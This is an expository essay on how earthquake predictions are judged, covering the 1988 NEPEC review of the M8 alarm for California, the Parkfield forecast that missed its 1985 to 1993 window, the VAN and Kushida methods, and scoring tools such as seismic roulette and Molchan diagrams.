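The rectangle and the circles had the same centre, near Yosemite National Park, and the 900 km circle covered about as much ground as the rectangle. But the rectangle's southern edge ran along latitude 34 degrees, through Los Angeles, so a great earthquake under Long Beach, a little further south, would have fallen outside the rectangle but inside the 900 km circle. Nobody at the meeting had a map of the whole area.

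Keilis-Borok explained the change in the alarm's end date from 1987 to 1988 as a misprint. Minster found this plausible, because M8's alarms were supposed to last five years and this one had started in January 1984. But eight of the 18 alarms in the same preprint table lasted only four years, and he could find no reason for this. The later extension to 1991 came from new data. M8's rules legitimately allow an alarm to continue if the pattern persists, but users have to be able to tell when an alarm has been extended and why.

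They also have to know what ends an alarm early. According to the preprint, a strong earthquake did not end an M8 alarm. When Robert Wallace asked what would happen if a magnitude 8 struck the next day, Keilis-Borok said it would end this alarm, but he did not know whether a magnitude 7 would.

After the afternoon session, Updike sat down with Keilis-Borok to write out which predictions were in force. The next day, Thomas McEvilly wanted the council to ignore the extra 100 km at each end, which he considered an off-the-cuff change. Sykes and Wayne Thatcher disagreed and wanted the extra distance on the record, in case an earthquake struck there and people argued over whether the prediction had succeeded.

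Keilis-Borok told the council that Soviet review committees did not consider a forecast with such an uncertain location accurate enough to be called an earthquake prediction.

### The missing probability

Sykes had asked in November 1987 for the probability of the earthquake and the probability that one would occur by chance. Keilis-Borok gave neither in June. He said the probability was certainly higher than usual, "but if you ask for a number you are vulnerable." Aki then pressed him for at least a range. Keilis-Borok replied that the algorithm did not allow such a calculation, though he tended to believe the probability was above 50%.

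Keilis-Borok had reported that 22 of the method's 30 alarms worldwide were followed by a strong earthquake. Minster asked whether an advisory to California could therefore describe the alarm as reliable about two times in three. Keilis-Borok thought it might do so for the world as a whole, and that the reliability in California was probably higher, but he would not give a probability for a five-year period. He suggested that the state start taking some action instead of worrying about the number.

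This left officials with no way to decide how much action to take. The council could not even tell whether the danger rose or fell toward the end of the window.

### Whether anyone else could run the method

Much of the questioning was about the settings. McEvilly asked why alarms lasted five years and whether 100 would work as well. Keilis-Borok said the length of the catalogues had determined the choice. Thatcher asked how the group had narrowed down its list of patterns, and was told that some came from intuition and others from experience. James Davis was struck by how much the group had fitted to get its results, including the geography and timing as well as the thresholds.

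Another question was which earthquakes had set off the alarm. The alarm remained when the group left out the Coast Ranges but disappeared without the Sierra Nevada. Sykes asked whether the program had treated the earthquakes around Mammoth Lakes, in the Sierra, as one large shock with aftershocks or as a swarm, since the choice affected at least two of the measures. Keilis-Borok said he would have to consult his catalogue.

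After spending much of a month on his review, Minster concluded that the preprint did not contain enough information for anyone to write a program that duplicated the results. Some equations contradicted each other, and it gave no details of the fitting procedure. One formula compared the total number of main shocks to date with the total expected from the earlier trend. Minster found this puzzling and suggested comparing only the last six years with the trend, because he thought that would be more sensitive. The two comparisons are algebraically the same, since the earlier earthquakes appear in both totals and cancel out. If a specialist could miss this after weeks of work, the preprint was a poor basis for an independent check.

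Minster wanted to know how far the result depended on choices that nobody had written down, though he didn't suspect the group of miscalculating. He proposed two tests with scrambled catalogues, in which the times and places of earthquakes are random. In the first, Americans and Soviets would run M8 unchanged on the scrambled data to see how often its alarms succeeded by luck. In the second, they would repeat the whole fitting process on such data. If they could produce an equally successful algorithm from catalogues with no real pattern, M8's record would be evidence only of skilful fitting.

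### Ellsworth's calculation

William Ellsworth, a USGS seismologist on the council, supplied the missing probability. He first needed a baseline, which depended on old earthquakes of uncertain magnitude. At least four and perhaps seven earthquakes in the region had reached magnitude 7.5 between 1812 and 1987.

He calculated a low rate from the earthquakes of 1812, 1857, 1872, 1906 and 1952, which form four intervals over about 140 years, or 0.029 earthquakes a year. For a high rate, he left out 1812 and counted all six candidates from 1857 to 1952, which form five intervals over about 95 years, or 0.052 a year. The Poisson formula gives a probability of at least one earthquake in five years of 13% for the low rate and 23% for the high one.

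He then estimated the effect of an alarm. In the group's tests, 10 of 12 large earthquakes, or five-sixths, had occurred during alarms, and the alarms took up about one-sixth of the space and time. The rate during alarms was therefore higher than average by a factor of

(5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5

Outside alarms it was one-fifth of the average. Ellsworth multiplied his two rates by five and applied the Poisson formula again.

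| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run earthquakes a year | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Probability in five years | 13% | 23% |
| Earthquakes a year during an alarm | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Probability in five years of alarm | 52% | 73% |
| Probability gain | about 4 | about 3 |

The gain is less than five because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so multiplying the rate has less effect as the probability rises.

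These figures support Keilis-Borok's guess of more than 50% only if M8 does as well on future earthquakes as on those in the group's tests, and as well in California as elsewhere. Many of the test earthquakes were in the catalogues before anyone wrote the program. The sample is also very small. A standard 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 10 in 12 runs from about 52% to 98%, so the factor of five could be anything from about three to six even if the tests were fair.

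If the alarms tended to fall in active places, the one-sixth of the map they covered could easily contain a third of the large earthquakes anyway, and the factor would be 2.5. The baseline rate is uncertain too. Ellsworth also estimated it from the number of smaller earthquakes in the area and got only 0.014 a year, though he set this result aside. That rate would have put the probability during an alarm at about 30%.

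In its letter to the Director of the USGS, the council put the gain at roughly three to six "if all of their claims are accepted at face value."

### The verdict and the outcome

Brian Tucker, California's acting State Geologist, said the council had not held Keilis-Borok to the standards it would demand from someone of less stature. The prediction included no probability, and its area, magnitude and dates had emerged mainly through questioning. McEvilly agreed, but he still wanted someone in the United States to evaluate the technique.

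Tucker's objection is fair about the wording of the prediction, since the council spent much of a day helping a famous visitor define his own prediction. But Keilis-Borok had a stronger method to offer than Brady or Browning. His rules existed as computer code, with a copy at UCLA, and he had tried them outside the region where he wanted to use them. The council therefore had reason to consider the method worth studying, even though the prediction was poorly specified.

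The council recommended independent research, better catalogues and an attempt to duplicate the results on an American computer. It advised the authorities in both states against taking special measures for the time being, because the method was poorly documented and the area was so large. Robert Wesson had given another reason. He noted that a separate report on the San Andreas fault, which the council had recently endorsed, already gave high probabilities for southern California, so a member of Congress who believed it would not need to do anything more because of M8.

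When the conclusions reached Moscow by telex, Keilis-Borok replied that he did not understand the one about documentation and public action. He hoped, for the council's sake, that it was not based on Ellsworth's notes.

No earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more struck California or western Nevada by the end of 1991. The Landers earthquake struck the Mojave Desert in June 1992, but it was too late and, at magnitude 7.3, too small. The group had published its prediction in the autumn of 1986, so the alarm was public for a little over five years. On Ellsworth's figures, the chance of no such earthquake in five years was 27 to 48% if M8 worked as claimed and 77 to 87% if it did not. The miss was therefore about two or three times as likely if M8 did not work, which lowers confidence in the method but does not settle whether it works.

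The Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989, at about magnitude 6.9, shows the value of Updike's written statement. Keilis-Borok and three colleagues later published a paper describing an intermediate-term prediction made before the earthquake. But Keilis-Borok had told the council that even a magnitude 7.0 would not fulfil the M8 alarm. A second program, CN, had an alarm in force for magnitude 6.4 or more in northern California, but according to the June 1988 statement it ran only until February 1989. The rules allowed the group to extend that alarm as new data came in. To count Loma Prieta as a success, a judge would need a record of the extension dated before the earthquake.

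### The desert prediction of 2004

By 2003 Keilis-Borok was at UCLA, where he and a team from several countries were using a newer method for shorter alarms. The team looked for long chains of small earthquakes, then checked whether certain other patterns had appeared nearby in the preceding years. If they had, the team declared a nine-month alarm.

The method seemed to start well. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Prediction of Quake Gets Experts Talking*, the team told other scientists in June 2003 to expect an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or larger within nine months, somewhere along a 310-mile (500 km) stretch of California. On 22 December, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck near San Simeon, towards the southern end of that stretch. The team had also predicted a magnitude 8.1 earthquake off Hokkaido, Japan, that year.

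Its next prediction was for an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more in the southern Californian desert by 5 September 2004. The area covered 12,000 square miles (31,000 square km), about a twentieth of the 900 km circle of 1988. Unlike the 1988 prediction, this one included a probability, which Lee (2004), in *Predicted California quake never occurs*, gives as 50%, or five times the normal level.

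CEPEC reviewed the prediction on the state's behalf. It called the method "a legitimate approach in earthquake prediction research" (Lee, 2004, *New method predicts earthquake in SoCal*; Los Angeles Times, *Strong Quake Predicted to Hit Desert by Sept. 5*), but found the physical basis for the prediction unsubstantiated. It also estimated a chance of about 10% that such an earthquake would occur at random in the area before the deadline. The region had produced two earthquakes above magnitude 7 since 1992. Because the area was large, CEPEC advised against special public policy actions, in almost the same words NEPEC used in 1988.

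CEPEC had accepted the prediction as fit to be tested, but it had not found the 50% figure credible or recommended that anyone act on the prediction. Some people nevertheless described its decision as an endorsement. Two USGS scientists, Lucy Jones and Ned Field, mapped nine possible versions of the predicted earthquake, some of which would have damaged Palm Springs or San Bernardino.

The deadline passed without the predicted earthquake. Keilis-Borok told the Daily Bruin that the team would use its errors to improve its models, but it was too early to change the methodology. Michael Reichle, the acting State Geologist, still considered the approach legitimate and thought three attempts were too few to judge it.

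A rough calculation supports Reichle. Suppose all three predictions claimed a 50% chance of an earthquake against a baseline of 10%, although the baselines for the first two may have been quite different. Each hit then favours the method by five to one, and the miss favours the baseline by 1.8 to one. Together they favour the method by about 14 to one. Five more misses would reverse that result, and undisclosed misses could not be ruled out. In April 2004, Keilis-Borok said his group had made other forecasts that he would not disclose, because he feared that publicity would cause disruption while scientists were still assessing the method (*Scientist predicts earthquake by Sept 5*, agency report in China Daily, 2004).

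His concern was reasonable, particularly after what had happened in Peru. But a forecaster can avoid publicity and still leave a complete record by sending each forecast to other scientists beforehand, as the team had done before San Simeon.

### The global test of M8

A global test gives defenders of M8 a better reply to its critics than any single Californian prediction. Since 1992 they have run the algorithm in real time around the world, updating its alarms every six months, mainly to predict earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. The USGS published a design for the test in 1992. The test answers the objection that the group had fitted the algorithm's settings to past earthquakes, because the alarms are now issued before the earthquakes they are meant to predict.

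To judge the results, the defenders need to know how often random guesses would succeed. In *Testing earthquake prediction methods* (2005), Vladimir Kossobokov, who developed M8 with Keilis-Borok, explains their baseline as a game of "seismic roulette". The wheel has one sector for each event in a large catalogue of past earthquakes. The forecaster puts a chip on each sector whose earthquake lies inside an alarm, and every new target earthquake is a turn of the wheel. An alarm in a busy zone therefore requires many chips, and one in an area without earthquakes requires none. Counting chips measures the size of an alarm more fairly than counting square kilometres, and it partly corrects the weakness in Ellsworth's one-sixth.

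If the alarms cover a share μ of the wheel, the chance that random bets catch at least *n* of *N* earthquakes is

Σ C(*N*, *k*) μᵏ (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *n* to *N*

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* earthquakes from *N*.

*Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* covers the years 1992 to 1997, when five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more occurred in the test area. The M8 algorithm predicted all five, with alarms covering 36% of the area and time tested, weighted by how often earthquakes occur in each place. The chance of doing this by luck is 0.36⁵, or 0.6%. A second algorithm, MSc, narrows M8's alarms to smaller areas. It predicted four of the five with alarms covering 18% by the same measure.

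For earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more, the threshold used in California, M8 did much worse. It predicted 10 of 19 with 40% under alarm. Random guessing would have predicted 7.6 on average, and 10 or more about 19% of the time. The paper suggests that a worldwide change in seismic activity may have been responsible, since the rate of the largest earthquakes doubled between 1993 and 1996. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the results were known.

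M8's alarms covered 40% of the wheel and caught 53% of the earthquakes, so the rate during alarms was only 1.3 times the average. Ellsworth had used a factor of five. With 1.3, his calculation gives a five-year probability for California of 17 to 29%, against a baseline of 13 to 23%. The sample is small and the true factor could be higher, but the council was right not to rely on the group's early tests.

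For magnitude 8 and above, the later results were no longer perfect but still good. Kossobokov reports that between 1992 and 2003 M8 missed 22% of the earthquakes, with alarms covering 30% of the wheel. That miss rate would fit two misses in nine, and random guessing would do at least that well only about 0.4% of the time. From 1985 to 2009, M8 caught more than half of the roughly two dozen earthquakes of this size in the monitored area. In 2020 its defenders reported the results of 30 years of testing and claimed more than 99% confidence that M8 beats random guessing, now for magnitude 7.5 and above as well as for magnitude 8.

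The 99% confidence level is evidence that M8 does better than random guessing, not that it is 99% reliable. As Kossobokov himself points out, any method with even a tiny advantage over random guessing will reach any chosen confidence level, given enough earthquakes. An official deciding whether to act needs to know how large the advantage is. From 1992 to 2003, the earthquake rate during alarms was about 2.6 times the average. That is scientifically useful but a modest basis for action when each alarm covers a circle 1,300 km across for five years.

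The roulette baseline also treats earthquakes as independent in time, although they often cluster. Kossobokov took another group's forecast maps for 2002 to 2004 and tested them against earthquakes from ten years earlier. The maps could not contain any warning of those earthquakes, yet the results differed from random guessing, and he attributes such differences to natural clustering. His test included aftershocks and much smaller earthquakes, so it does not apply directly to M8's targets. But M8 declares alarms where activity has recently increased, so some of its success could come from clustering. A baseline that included clustering would show how much M8 adds.

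Kossobokov's main purpose in that paper was to apply the roulette test to the rival daily forecasts that Jackson and Yan Kagan issued for the western Pacific. These forecasts easily beat random guessing when he counted aftershocks, but did not beat it when he counted only the 151 main shocks. He also added each method's percentage of misses to its percentage of alarm, a measure on which random guessing scores about 100% and lower is better. M8 scored 52%, and the rival forecasts scored 83% at best, even with aftershocks included. A fair comparison would have tested both methods on the same earthquakes, but M8's targets were earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the world, and the rival's were earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in one region.

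## An endorsed forecast that missed its window: Parkfield, 1985 to 2004

Three and a half years before NEPEC examined the M8 alarm, it endorsed a forecast for a short stretch of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The USGS's April 1985 announcement, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement*, gave a probability of over 90% that an earthquake, likely of magnitude 5.5 to 6, would occur there between 1985 and 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, neither NEPEC nor its Californian counterpart had approved an earthquake prediction before. The earthquake did not occur until September 2004.

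### Six dates and a straight line

*The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) based its forecast on the dates of six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.9. Adding the mean to June 1966 gives mid-1988.

William Bakun and Allan Lindh, both of the USGS, believed these were "characteristic earthquakes", meaning the same piece of fault had broken repeatedly in much the same way. The evidence for the later ones was good. Instruments in the Netherlands had recorded nearly identical waves in 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two earthquakes had also started at the same point and run southeast along the fault, and each had followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes. The evidence for 1857 was much thinner. That date comes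 from the foreshocks of a great earthquake further south, which probably started near Parkfield.

In their simple model, the plates load the fault at a steady 2.8 cm a year, and it breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. Each earthquake releases 60 cm of slip, which takes about 21 years (60 ÷ 2.8) to build up again.

The 1934 earthquake did not fit the pattern because it came only 12 years after the previous one. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a burst of foreshocks had set it off before the stress reached the limit. Their model allowed for early earthquakes but not late ones. The fault still slipped the usual 60 cm in 1934, which left it with less stress than usual, so the next earthquake did not come until 1966, 32 years later. The two intervals add up to 44 years, twice the mean interval.

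The explanation is plausible but rests on a single case. A draft of the paper, reprinted in Shearer (1985), *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, mentions isolated shocks of about magnitude 5 in 1939, 1956 and 1975 that set off nothing.

To get a date and a margin of error, Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to the dates. They left out 1934, since it had not occurred at the stress limit, but kept its number, so that 1966 was still the sixth. The line then gives a date for the seventh. The usual 95% margin for a new point on such a line is

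*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (7 − *m*)²/*S*)

where *n* is the number of dates used, *m* is the mean of their numbers, *S* is the sum of the squared differences from that mean, *s* is the typical scatter of the dates around the line, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For the five dates, this is 3.18 × 1.1 × 1.47, or about 5.2 years, the margin in the paper. The second row of the table applies the same formula to all six dates.

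| Dates used | Fitted line (*I* = number of the earthquake) | Date of the seventh | 95% window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, without 1934 | 1836.2 + 21.7 *I* | 1988.0 | ± 5.2 years, or late 1982 to early 1993 |
| All six | 1837.6 + 20.8 *I* | 1983.2 | ± 16.6 years, or 1966 to 1999 |

Leaving out one date narrowed the window by more than two-thirds and moved its centre nearly five years later, from a past spring to a future one.

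Both rows assume that the fault ruptures on a regular schedule. A more cautious forecaster could have assumed only that the next interval would be similar to the previous five. Those intervals had a standard deviation of about seven years, and because there were so few of them, the 95% window for the next earthquake runs from 1966 to 2010. That window would have been almost useless for planning an experiment, but the six dates could not support a narrower one without the model.

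Bakun and Lindh knew that the margin was fragile. In a note at the end of the paper they called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited", because the sample was so small. The same note gives two other figures. A separate analysis of long-term probabilities put the chance of the earthquake by spring 1993 at 67%. If Parkfield earthquakes were random, with the same average interval, the chance over those 8.2 years would be

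1 − exp(−8.2/21.9) = 31%

So the forecast did have a baseline, though few people outside the field would have found it.

### What the council endorsed

Lindh presented the forecast to NEPEC on 16 November 1984. According to Shearer's minutes, the council endorsed "the general aspects" of a prediction that a magnitude 6 earthquake would happen in the Parkfield area by 1988, plus or minus four years. The draft given to members had a margin of 1.8 years, and the paper published nine months later had a margin of 5.2 years, although the earthquake dates had not changed. Bakun and Lindh got the 1.8 years by doubling the typical distance between the five dates and the line fitted to them. This method ignored the uncertainty in the line.

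The minutes contain no question about the omission of 1934. Most of the recorded comments concern the opportunity Parkfield offered. Robert Wallace wanted a decision that day, as a dry run for a formal warning. Earlier in the meeting, John Davies and Thomas McEvilly had warned that the council might lose its impartiality if it helped choose sites and gather data. McEvilly had a particular reason to be careful, since the idea of a characteristic Parkfield earthquake came from his own research with Bakun.

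The council had questioned Brian Brady for two days about his Peru forecast, but it dealt with Parkfield in less than a day. Some of the difference was justified, because anyone with the six earthquake dates and a statistics textbook could reproduce Bakun and Lindh's result, while nobody could reproduce Brady's. But a reproducible method can still depend on a doubtful choice, and a panel that wants an experiment to go ahead may not look hard for one.

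The forecast now had three probabilities, 95% in the paper's main text, over 90% in the announcement and 67% in the note. The choice among them affects how much a miss should count against the forecast. Under the random baseline, the chance of no earthquake by spring 1993 was 69%. A miss would therefore favour the baseline by about 14 to one if the forecast was 95%, seven to one if it was 90%, and two to one if it was 67%.

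Bakun and Lindh predicted that the rupture would begin under Middle Mountain, at the northwest end, where the fault bends by five degrees. It would then run southeast for 20 to 25 km and stop near Gold Hill, where the fault trace steps sideways by a kilometre. They added that it might continue past Gold Hill and grow to magnitude 6.5 or 7. NEPEC also wanted this possibility mentioned, with a magnitude of 7 to 7.5, but the announcement called the evidence for it speculative.

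The forecast was less specific about what would count as a success. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, found the terms "about 6", "near Parkfield" and even "along the San Andreas fault" too loose in the plan that the USGS later based on the forecast. The choice of magnitude scale alone could matter, since the 1966 earthquake was 5.6 on the local scale then used in California but about 6.0 on the moment scale that has largely replaced it. More than two years after the forecast window closed, Michael and Jones proposed a threshold of moment magnitude 5.7, with surface rupture between latitudes 35°45′ and 36° north, within 5 km of the mapped fault.

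### The experiment and its alert levels

The USGS and California each contributed $1 million to install instruments in the area. A laser measured lines 5 to 8 km long to within about a millimetre, strainmeters in boreholes recorded tiny squeezes of the rock, and creepmeters across the fault recorded slow slip. The scientists wanted to record the earthquake up close and, if possible, warn of it hours or days ahead.

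They had some reason for hope, because in 1966 an irrigation pipe across the fault broke nine hours before the earthquake, and visitors saw fresh cracks in the ground 12 days before it. But according to the draft paper, cracks tend to appear in that valley every spring as the clay dries. Bakun (1988) wrote in *The USGS plan for short-term prediction of the anticipated Parkfield earthquake* that a short-term warning might be possible if the next earthquake followed the characteristic pattern.

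The plan had four alert levels, which unusual creep or a possible foreshock could trigger. The USGS later raised the earthquake thresholds, and the table gives both versions. The probabilities are those the USGS lists for the later scheme.

| Level | Original trigger, magnitude | Later trigger, for shocks under Middle Mountain | Chance of the main shock within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.68% |
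| C | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.8% |
| B | 3.5 | 4.7 | 11% |
| A | 4.5 | A repeat of the magnitude 5 foreshock of 1934 and 1966 | 37% |

Only a level A alert would lead the state's Office of Emergency Services to issue a public warning. According to USGS, an A alert counted as a false alarm if the earthquake did not follow within 72 hours. The alert system was better specified than the forecast behind it, because officials knew beforehand what would trigger a warning, who would issue it and when it would lapse.

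The 37% was shakier than it looked. Michael and Jones reconstructed it from the plan and an unpublished manuscript. Under Middle Mountain, earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more had occurred at a yearly rate of

*N* = 73.1 × 10^(−0.62*M*)

For magnitude 4.5, the rate is 0.12 a year, or about one earthquake every eight years. The planners assumed that half of all Parkfield main shocks would have a magnitude 5 foreshock, which gives 0.5 ÷ 21.7, or 0.023 foreshocks a year. Dividing 0.023 by 0.12 gave a chance of about 0.2 that any such earthquake was a foreshock. They reduced this to allow for main shocks that came after the three days, then combined it with Bakun and Lindh's long-term forecast to reach 37%.

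The division does not produce a true probability, because for earthquakes above about magnitude 5.6 the answer is greater than one. Michael and Jones preferred

*P* = *F* / (*F* + *B*)

where *B* is the rate of ordinary earthquakes of the given magnitude and *F* is the rate of foreshocks. *F* equals the yearly chance of the main shock multiplied by the share of main shocks with such a foreshock. The planners' share was three times the average for similar faults in California. It came mainly from two earthquakes, and Michael and Jones found that the difference from other faults was not statistically significant. The plan had also used 15% for the yearly chance of the main shock, a figure from the 1985 model. Replacing it with 10% lowers the alert probabilities by about a third. An error in the long-term forecast had therefore passed straight into the short-term warnings.

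A magnitude 4.5 earthquake triggered the first A alert in October 1992, and a second A alert followed in November 1993. Both were false alarms, although two in a row would happen 40% of the time even if each alert had the stated 37% chance of being correct. Under the later thresholds, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake would trigger only a level C alert.

### The review of 1993

As the window was closing, NEPEC set up a working group under Bradford Hager of MIT to evaluate the forecast and the experiment. The group concluded in its USGS report, *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, that the model was too simple. Reanalysis of land surveys showed that the ground had moved by different amounts in the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, so they had not been exact repeats. Researchers had also found ten earthquakes above magnitude 5.5 within 100 km of Parkfield that earlier catalogues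 had missed, and they were no longer sure that all the early Parkfield shocks had broken the same patch of fault.

The group's main criticism concerned the probability. Bakun and Lindh had calculated how far the date might vary if their model was right, but had not included the chance that it was wrong. A simple way to do so is to average the two possibilities. If *q* is the probability that the model is right, and the random baseline applies otherwise, the chance of an earthquake by spring 1993 is

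0.95*q* + 0.31(1 − *q*)

If *q* is one-half, this comes to 63%, close to the 67% in the note. To justify announcing 90%, a forecaster would have had to be about 92% sure of the model, which is a lot of confidence in an idea that required setting aside one of six observations.

The working group still considered Parkfield the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, with a chance of about 10% a year. It recommended that the USGS continue the experiment for the long term, and called the idea that the experiment had failed because the window had closed a misconception. That was fair, since the instruments were still recording, but the forecast had failed.

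NEPEC discussed the findings in June 1993. According to Frizzell's *Proceedings* of that meeting (1994), Ray Weldon, a council member who had served on the working group, said the failure was really that of the characteristic earthquake model, and that they had been too confident in it. Bakun, by then also a member, replied that the model was still open to debate and that the term meant different things to different people. He was puzzled that a magnitude 4.5 earthquake so close to the expected starting point had not triggered the main shock, since calculations suggested that the fault had regained the strain it released in 1966.

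### The earthquake of 28 September 2004

*Comparison with the forecast*, from the California Integrated Seismic Network, checks the 1985 forecast against the 2004 Parkfield earthquake.

| Feature | Written down by 1985 | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, and never late | More than 11 years after the window closed |
| Size | About magnitude 6 | Moment magnitude 6.0 |
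| Place | The section between Middle Mountain and Gold Hill | The same section |
| Direction | From the northwest end to the southeast | From the southeast end to the northwest |
| Foreshock | Magnitude 5 shortly before, as in 1934 and 1966, but not certain | None, even of magnitude 0 |

The missing foreshock was not strictly a failure, because Bakun and Lindh's draft included a scenario with neither foreshocks nor creep, in which the earthquake would probably strike without a short-term warning. The error in the rupture's direction is harder to excuse, because they had designed much of the experiment around a rupture starting under Middle Mountain.

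The earthquake came late, but it struck where the instruments were. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) describes it as the first large earthquake to strike in the middle of a dense network designed to record it. The network recorded no obvious precursors. If the instruments had been elsewhere, believers in precursors could have said that nobody had looked closely enough.

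### What the miss counts against

CISN concluded that the earthquake fulfilled some elements of the forecast but that the timing "clearly failed". The conference summary *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (2006) also places the 2004 rupture and the earlier ones within the expected region of the fault. On this view, Bakun and Lindh forecast the location and size correctly and were wrong only about the timing.

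Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judge the prediction much more harshly. They argue that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one, and that anyone using a simple baseline would have expected the 2004 earthquake. They also consider the prediction too vague to meet the accepted definition, and say that the characteristic earthquake model has failed wider tests.

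If earthquakes occurred at random with the average interval that Bakun and Lindh used, the chance of at least one magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield between the start of 1985 and September 2004 would be 59%. Someone who knew only that six such earthquakes had occurred there since 1857 could have named the place and the approximate size. The 1985 model added a date, which was wrong. Without the date, the forecast is only that Parkfield will have another magnitude 6 earthquake some day, which the 1976 panel would have called valuable but not a prediction.

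Jackson and Kagan are right that the forecast's wording was vague, but the vagueness did not affect the verdict. They say that no significant earthquake occurred anywhere near Parkfield between 1985 and 1993, so the forecast failed under every reasonable reading of "about 6" and "near Parkfield".

The evidence from Parkfield on the characteristic earthquake model is more mixed. The strict version, with identical ruptures and no late earthquakes, is no longer tenable. Sykes, who had chaired NEPEC when it endorsed the forecast, had already rejected exact repetition in *Intermediate- and long-term earthquake prediction* (1995), noting that a section of the San Andreas south of San Francisco broke alone in 1989 but together with its neighbours in 1838 and 1906. He still held that large earthquakes on a given section recur at roughly regular intervals, and Parkfield's seven earthquakes are compatible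 with that. CISN puts their irregularity, roughly the standard deviation of the intervals divided by the mean, at 0.44, and most such sequences fall between 0.3 and 0.7. By that standard the 2004 earthquake was not late. But Jackson and Kagan object that the newer versions of the model have more adjustable parameters and are harder to prove wrong, and a model that allows intervals of both 12 and 38 years cannot give a narrow forecast window.

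NEPEC had accepted the forecast as testable, as credible and as a reason to act. The decision to act holds up best, because instruments and brochures in a thinly populated valley would have been worth their cost even if the probability had been only the baseline 31%. The forecast probability of 90% does not hold up. The council was right that the forecast could be tested, but its endorsement could guarantee no more than that, because no review in 1984 could have established that the fault would rupture on schedule.

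An earlier version of the forecast might have been harder to judge. The line through all six dates pointed to the spring of 1983, and on 2 May 1983 an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 struck Coalinga, 40 km northeast of Parkfield and off the San Andreas fault. If Bakun and Lindh had predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 "near Parkfield" for that spring, and published the forecast a year or two before, many people would have counted Coalinga as a success. Seismologists would then have had less reason to re-examine the 1934 earthquake or to ask how sure they were of the model. At the 1993 meeting, one council member did ask whether Coalinga had been the predicted event.

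## Tests that admit forecasts only in a fixed format, and how forecasts are scored

At Parkfield, only the Coalinga earthquake raised the question of whether a near miss should count. In Greece, seismologists argued over the same question for a series of predictions made with VAN, an electrical-signal method named after the initials of Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos.

### Why the two sides counted differently

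In 1996 the journal *Geophysical Research Letters* carried a long debate about whether the VAN group's predictions had succeeded more often than expected by chance. According to Luen and Stark's *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008), the two sides disagreed about how many earthquakes the group had predicted, whether its statements were too vague to count as predictions, whether it had adjusted parts of them afterwards, and which baseline to use.

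The group had sent telegrams before its claimed successes, but Jackson objected that the telegrams did not fully specify the earthquakes. All the published statistical evaluations therefore involved subjective decisions made after the event.

In one Japanese case, looser scoring tolerances doubled the success rate of earthquake predictions. The Kushidas, who listened for distant FM radio stations that they believed became audible before earthquakes, issued 92 predictions between 2000 and 2003 that mentioned a possible magnitude of 5.5 or more. Uyeda and Kumamoto (2004), in *Evaluation of the Kushida Method of short-term earthquake prediction*, checked them against the 49 earthquakes of that size in the region. When they required the date to be right within a day, the magnitude within 0.5 and the place roughly within the stated area, 20% of the predictions succeeded. When they allowed ten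 days, a full unit of magnitude and an extra 100 km, 40% did. Either set of tolerances could be reasonable, but looser ones also let in more lucky hits, so both percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline calculated with the same tolerances.

VAN's defenders reply that the signals precede earthquakes more often than chance can explain. *Statistical Significance of Earth's Electric and Magnetic Field Variations Preceding Earthquakes* examines Greek signals since the 1980s and reports a significant link with earthquakes at four delays: 3 to 9 days, 18 to 24 days, 43 to 47 days and 58 to 62 days. The shortest delay applies to single signals, and the others apply to longer bursts of signals. One burst, on 30 April 1995, came 46 days before a destructive magnitude 6.5 earthquake at Egion. According to the paper, since the mid-1990s the VAN group has issued predictions only when it expected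 a magnitude of at least 6.0.

This is a more definite claim than the telegrams made. However, the four ranges together cover 24 of the first 62 days after a signal, and the group drew them from the same record it uses to support them. The paper also counts signals that came up to five and a half months before an earthquake. To test the claim, the group would have to fix the delays, areas and magnitudes, then report what followed every new signal, including those with no earthquake after them.

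### Misses and the share of space and time under alarm

A forecaster can always miss fewer earthquakes by declaring more alarms. Seismologists therefore use a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of target earthquakes missed on the vertical axis against the share of space and time under alarm on the horizontal axis. A forecaster who never declares an alarm sits at the top left, and one who declares a permanent alarm everywhere sits at the bottom right. Random guessing falls, on average, on the straight line between those corners, and a method with skill falls below it.

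On that line, the two shares always add up to 100%, which is why Kossobokov could compare methods by adding them. M8's 22% missed and 30% under alarm put it well below the line. A method with an adjustable threshold produces a curve of such points. Luen and Stark suggest adjusting rival methods until their alarms take up the same share of space and time, then comparing how many earthquakes each predicts.

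They also describe a related score that Shi, Liu and Zhang used for China's official annual predictions of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above between 1990 and 1998. Those researchers divided the country into 3,743 cells and calculated

*R* = (share of earthquake cells predicted) − (share of quiet cells with false alarms)

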